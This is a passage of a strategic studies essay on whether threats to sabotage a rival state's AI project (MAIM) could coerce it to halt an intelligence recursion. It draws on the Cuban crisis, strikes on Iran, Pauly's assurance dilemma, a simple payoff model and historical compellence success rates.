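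Some strategists want countries to prepare in this way before any crisis. Mazarr recommends dispersing, concealing and defending AI infrastructure, along with a mutual promise not to attack it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes discouraging conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A country that followed this advice could withstand the measures on the lower rungs of the ladder, so a coercer would have to start with harsher ones or give up.

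A deadline forces the target to decide. The target also learns how long it has to hide its work, speed it up, or attack the forces that threaten it. If the date passes and the coercer does not act, the target will find the next threat harder to believe. The coercer may therefore feel it has to attack to protect its reputation, even if talks are making progress.

How well either approach would work depends on the speed of the recursion, about which Abecassis disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja. If a rival needs two weeks to take each step on the ladder, see the effect and wait for an answer, four steps would take eight weeks. A recursion lasting ten days would be over before the rival finished the first step. In a recursion that short, an ultimatum would have to expire within hours or a few days, and in that time the target would have to understand the demand, agree to it and prove that it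 had stopped.

A frightened government would probably attack without making a demand first. A coercive threat against a recursion this fast has a realistic chance of working only if the government makes it before the recursion starts, and a threat made that early is deterrence rather than coercive diplomacy.

If the recursion lasts eight months, there is time for all four steps, but the target also has time to take countermeasures. In that case, a mixed approach looks more promising, with one or two limited attacks followed by a deadline and a precise demand. Kennedy did something similar in 1962 when he moved from the quarantine to a next-day deadline.

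The coercer may not know which kind of recursion it faces. If AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, the second month may bring far more progress than the first, and a deadline that seemed short when the coercer set it may be too late. A government that feared this would have reason to attack early, even if the recursion was slow.

### Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. Iran is a useful test because its opponents tried covert sabotage, a deadline and open attack in turn.

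Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while making their failures hard to explain. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. This use of brute force delayed the program somewhat, but Iran replaced the damaged machines and went on enriching uranium. Stuxnet could hardly have worked as coercion, since it carried no demand and Iran did not know at first that anyone was attacking.

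In March 2025 President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing a new nuclear agreement and reportedly allowing two months to reach one. The letter was much closer to an ultimatum, although its demand was less clear than its deadline. After talks opened on April 12, the chief American negotiator first suggested Iran could keep enriching uranium at a low level, then said it must stop entirely.

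Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the next round of talks was due. Trump remarked that it was day 61. On June 19 the White House said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites on June 22. These events made the threat of force more credible but may have made future deadlines less useful. A government that has seen an attack come three days into an announced two-week period has less reason to think it is safe until the deadline.

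The attacks did serious damage, setting the program back by one to two years by the Pentagon's estimate. But the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. If copies of the models survived an attack on a recursion, the attackers could likewise destroy equipment but lose track of what worried them most. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, on a far larger scale.

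Iran's opponents had the means and the will to attack, but they still didn't get the agreement they wanted, so they used force. Their decision was also much easier than the one China or the United States would face over the other's AI program, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The target was harder to damage in one respect, because Iran had built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, whereas most datacenters stand in the open.

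In March 2026, as Iran attacked targets across the Gulf, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran was fighting a wider war, not trying to halt an intelligence recursion, so these were not maiming attacks in MAIM's sense. But they confirm that a state can disable a commercial datacenter with weapons much cheaper than hypersonic missiles. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, and a large AI project with spare computing power elsewhere might be able to move its work too.

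## Why a state might refuse even a credible threat

A government may refuse to stop its AI project even when it is certain that its rival can and will wreck the project. It may want the project more than the rival wants to end it, or it may expect to suffer just as much if it gives in.

### Who cares more

George thought coercive diplomacy was more likely to work when the coercer cared more about the outcome than its opponent did, and when the opponent could see this. He called this difference an asymmetry of motivation. Kennedy helped create one in 1962 by demanding only the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, which mattered less to Moscow than Castro's survival did.

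MAIM leaves little room for one side to have much more at stake than the other. The coercer fears that a rival's superintelligence will end its independence, but the rival may fear the same of the coercer's and believe that stopping would let the coercer build it first. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". Leaders who would risk losing control of AI to avoid falling behind would probably risk sabotage too.

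In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with more at stake can outbid a stronger opponent. The United States is far stronger militarily than North Korea, for example, but has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon concludes that nuclear states can resist coercion on matters important enough to them. An AI project would be that important to a government that thought national survival depended on it.

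Fearon doubts that advanced AI will put a nuclear power's survival at stake. To destroy a well-protected arsenal in a single strike, an attacker would have to get thousands of steps right in an operation it could never rehearse. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a bomb smuggled into the country. A coercer who accepted this argument would have less reason to threaten sabotage, and a target who accepted it would think it had less to lose by stopping its AI project. If only one government accepted it, the other would care more about the outcome, so the balance of motivation may depend on which government expects AI to change the military balance more.

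### The promise behind the threat

Schelling's example of a threat is "one more step and I shoot", which works only if the person believes that standing still will prevent the shot. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, thinks scholars have neglected this implied promise not to shoot. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), he uses the nuclear negotiations with Iran to argue that coercion depends on believable assurances as well as believable threats. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book on coercion, describes an "assurance dilemma", in which making a threat more credible tends to make the promise of restraint less credible.

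Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment even after complying. The coercer may have tied several demands to the same punishment, so meeting one does not prevent it. Another state, or a faction within the coercer's own government, may be able to punish the target anyway. Complying may also reveal secrets that lead to new demands.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state might refuse even a credible threat because complying might not end the danger of sabotage. The United States and China also quarrel over Taiwan and trade, so sabotage might continue over another dispute even after a government halted recursive AI development. Meeting China's demands would not protect an American lab from Russian sabotage. Inspectors sent to confirm the halt might also find other research that alarmed them.

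Japan's experience in 1941 shows how a coercer can lose a possible concession by adding demands. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book, Pauly describes how Japan offered significant concessions in late August to escape an American oil embargo. Roosevelt responded with two more conditions. The Americans also refused a further offer, and when Japan was ready to comply in November, they made ten additional demands. Pauly argues that Japan's leaders concluded the embargo would continue whatever they did. He acknowledges that this does not fully explain their decision to go to war, but it makes the decision less puzzling.

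Cyberattacks can also fail as coercion because victims doubt that complying will help. In 2017 hackers linked to North Korea used the WannaCry virus to lock files on about 230,000 computers and demanded a ransom. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid. Many doubted that paying would get their files back, and the hackers made little effort to restore them.

With AI, distrust is also part of the reason for making the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. If so, the United States would probably not trust a Russian or Chinese promise not to exploit a pause in American research. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his nuclear program in 2003 after long efforts to reassure him. Eight years later, American and British airpower helped topple him. A coercer's past betrayals do not rule out every later bargain,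 since Iran still made a nuclear agreement in 2015, but they give a target reason to ask for more than promises.

Under MAIM the vulnerability is mutual, so a state that stopped its own recursion could still sabotage its rival's if the rival raced ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention "joint off-switches", which would let states disable projects together. Both would be better assurances than a bare promise, provided the state that complied could still detect and reach its rival's project. It would have less reason for confidence if the rival had spent years building a superior arsenal of cyberattacks to make the original threat credible.

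### When defiance looks better than compliance

A simple model shows how threats and assurances interact. Suppose a government running an AI project has received a demand to halt it, and let:

- q be the chance, in its own estimation, that its rival will disable the project if it carries on;
- G be the value of success;
- L be the value of having the project disabled;
- A be the value of complying.

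If the government defies the threat, it can expect (1 − q)G + qL. It complies when A is greater than this.

The value of complying, A, depends on how likely the rival is to keep its promise. Let r be that probability, S the payoff if the rival keeps its promise, and D the payoff if it does not. Then A = rS + (1 − r)D.

For illustration, a government might value continuing its project without being sabotaged at 100 (G), continuing and being sabotaged at −20 (L), stopping without being betrayed at 40 (S), and stopping and then being betrayed at −60 (D). D is lower than L because a government that is betrayed after stopping has given up its project and may also face a stronger rival. If the government is certain it won't be betrayed, complying is worth 40, and it gives in once it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 50%. If it puts the chance of not being betrayed at 70%, complying is worth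 only 10, and it gives in only when it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 75%.

| Trust in the rival's promise (r) | Value of complying (A) | Chance of sabotage needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Above 50% |
| 0.9 | 30 | Above 58% |
| 0.7 | 10 | Above 75% |
| 0.5 | −10 | Above 92% |
| 0.4 or less | −20 or less | No chance is high enough |

The assurance dilemma appears when a coercer changes q and r together. Suppose the government puts the chance of sabotage at 60% and its trust at 0.9, so that it is just willing to comply. The rival then expands its cyber forces, which raises the expected chance of sabotage to 70% but also frightens the government, lowering its trust to 0.7. The government now needs the chance of sabotage to be above 75% to comply, so the expansion leads it to carry on.

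Trust is harder to sustain with several rivals. If the government has to rely on three of them and gives each an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all three will is about 73%.

Fear of losing control could help the coercer far more than a larger arsenal. Suppose the government comes to believe that even an unsabotaged project has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −500. The value of continuing without sabotage then falls from 100 to 40, the same as the value of a fully trusted bargain. If the government fully trusts the bargain, even a small chance of sabotage is enough to make it stop. With trust at 0.7, the chance of sabotage would have to exceed 50%, compared with 75% without the fear of catastrophe. A coercer might therefore do better to share evidence that recursion is dangerous than to find another way into the datacenter, although the government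 might suspect a trick.

These numbers are invented, and no cabinet would agree on a value for national survival. The model also treats the decision as a single choice, whereas a real government could comply partly, stall or cheat. The model is most useful for seeing which disagreements about MAIM would change the target's decision.

### If halting costs as much as sabotage

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a government that halts its AI program loses the program, which is roughly what it would lose in a maiming attack, so A equals L in the model. If success is worth more to the government than halting, it does better to continue whenever the chance of sabotage is below 100%, because it might succeed and has nothing extra to lose by trying.

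A state has more reason to refuse a credible threat when the demand is broad. If it gave up advanced chips altogether, as MIRI's earlier red line might require, it would be little better off than if its datacenters had been disabled. If it only had to stop an intelligence recursion, it would keep its computers, commercial services and human-led research, and so be much better off than after a destructive attack.

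Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant state would also have to pay for protection, even if no attack came. If this reduced the value of defiance by 30 points, and A and L were both −20, the government would comply once the chance of sabotage passed 75%. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to work, which might bring the chance back below 75%.

They also expect the coercer to escalate if milder measures fail. Suppose further attacks reduced the value of failed defiance from −20 to −100, while complying was still worth −20. The government would then give in if it thought defiance had more than a 60% chance of failing. Escalation answers the objection in principle, but it relies on the most severe threats, which a target has the most reason to doubt.

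Weak sabotage creates the opposite problem. If an attack would only delay the project, L might be 50, which is more than the 40 the government would get from complying with complete trust. The government would then continue the project even if it knew the attack was coming. Hendrycks and Khoja can still say that slowing a rival is useful when deterrence fails. But that benefit would come from the damage itself, so it would be brute force rather than coercion, and the coercer might have to keep attacking.

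### What the target might get in return

MAIM offers the target one large inducement, a share in the benefits of the supervised recursion that is meant to end the standoff. If this prospect raised the value of an honored bargain from 40 to 70, a government with trust of 0.7 would see its threshold for complying fall from 75% to about 58%. An inducement that large would do more to secure compliance than most plausible increases in the threat.

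The offer is vague because *Superintelligence Strategy* does not settle who would supervise the recursion or how large each state's share would be. The government would also have to stop long before it received anything. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that rewards work best when they continue for as long as the recipient behaves well. Regular access to jointly developed AI might meet that condition better than a promised share of a future superintelligence.

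The Cuban crisis shows that an assurance can matter separately from an inducement. Pauly treats Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba as an assurance and the removal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey as an inducement. He cites Soviet records indicating that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's letter of October 27, which offered the pledge but not the missile removal. Pauly thinks the pledge was enough, though he admits this is a minority view. For AI, the equivalent would be a convincing promise that a state that stops will not be overtaken or attacked.

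The coercer would probably have to stop its own project too. If China demanded that the United States halt an intelligence recursion while continuing its own, the United States could reasonably expect that complying would mean losing everything it feared losing. A halt by both sides would make compliance more valuable to the United States and easier to defend at home. But both governments would then have to prove that they had stopped, which would double the verification problem.

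The same limits would affect the United States and China differently, because the United States has more computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that it had ten units and China two. A ban on recursion alone would leave both with their chips and preserve the American advantage in ordinary AI research. Halving both would leave five and one, the same ratio. Capping both at two would take eight units from the United States and none from China. A government that seems to reject restraint may be rejecting only one of these formulas.

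The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, objects that China gains from slowing everyone else down while it tries to catch up. This is a good reason to refuse a pause that is one-sided or that China could secretly break, but a weaker reason to refuse a limit that binds both sides equally and that both can check. Even then, a country that expects to stay ahead may prefer to keep racing.

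A military bargain would also leave the commercial reasons to race in place. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the United States and China might rush to superintelligence for economic reasons even if each could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over the other. A coercer worried about losing control of AI would also need limits on commercial labs.

An agreement to slow AI development rather than halt it might give governments a more acceptable way to comply. Each government could, for instance, make its labs wait a fixed period between finishing one generation of models and starting to train the next.

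A waiting period is more definite than a demand to be cautious, and a government could adopt it as a safety measure without admitting it had yielded to a threat. If China and the United States adopted the same period, each would have something to offer the other. But waiting would slow a recursion without ending it, and a frightened rival might not accept that.

### Restraint without the threat

Some of MAIM's critics would drop the threat of sabotage and keep the reassurance. Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, watch each other closely, keep up in AI and make their societies harder to disrupt. He argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, when stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack rather than from a constant threat to strike first.

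Mazarr's strategy depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single step that lets one country dominate. If he is right, no step is worth a war, and a government can tolerate a rival's progress. His strategy is less useful if a recursion moves quickly or a rival is about to lose control of its AI, because the strategy includes no way to make the rival stop. Frelinger and Mueller accept a similar limitation in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which does not try to restrict the pace of AI.

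Karl Mueller considers how a state with a leading AI program could reassure its rivals and persuade them not to attack, perhaps through joint development, transparency or even deliberate vulnerability. He warns that reputations change slowly and that a state cannot make its datacenters both as safe and as vulnerable as possible. In a MAIM standoff, both sides would have to offer reassurance, the target by showing that it was not seeking dominance and the coercer by showing that it would leave alone a target that showed restraint.

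### How often compellence has worked

Past threats of this kind have failed more often than they have succeeded. In *When Do Threats Work?*, Pauly reports that American threats succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how they are counted. Coercers that were stronger than their targets succeeded 36% of the time.

Todd Sechser's dataset covers 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force. In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail" (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful if the target met all the demands without the coercer having to use much force. Nuclear-armed coercers succeeded about 20% of the time and others about 32%. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003) found success in roughly a third of its case studies, which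 were mostly from after the Cold War. Art and Cronin allowed for limited uses of force, so their figure does not measure quite the same thing as Sechser's.

Governments also choose when to make threats, which distorts all these rates. An opponent that is ready to give way may do so before anyone threatens it openly, so the cases that remain in the data involve more stubborn opponents. A government may also hold back a threat it expects to fail, which biases the rates in the other direction. Very few cases involve one nuclear superpower making demands of another, and none concerns a technology that both believe could decide their future. The record is a reason for caution about MAIM, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a MAIM threat is to succeed.

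In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates from personal judgment a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI and set it back six months or more, and a 60% chance that Washington would then give way. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

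Adding ten percentage points to each estimate raises the combined result to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. The estimates also affect one another, because China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. Delaney's figure for American compliance is well above the historical rates, and if the United States complied only a third of the time, the combined estimate would fall to 14%. However, Delaney also thinks China might limit its own AI in exchange, which many past coercers did not offer to do.
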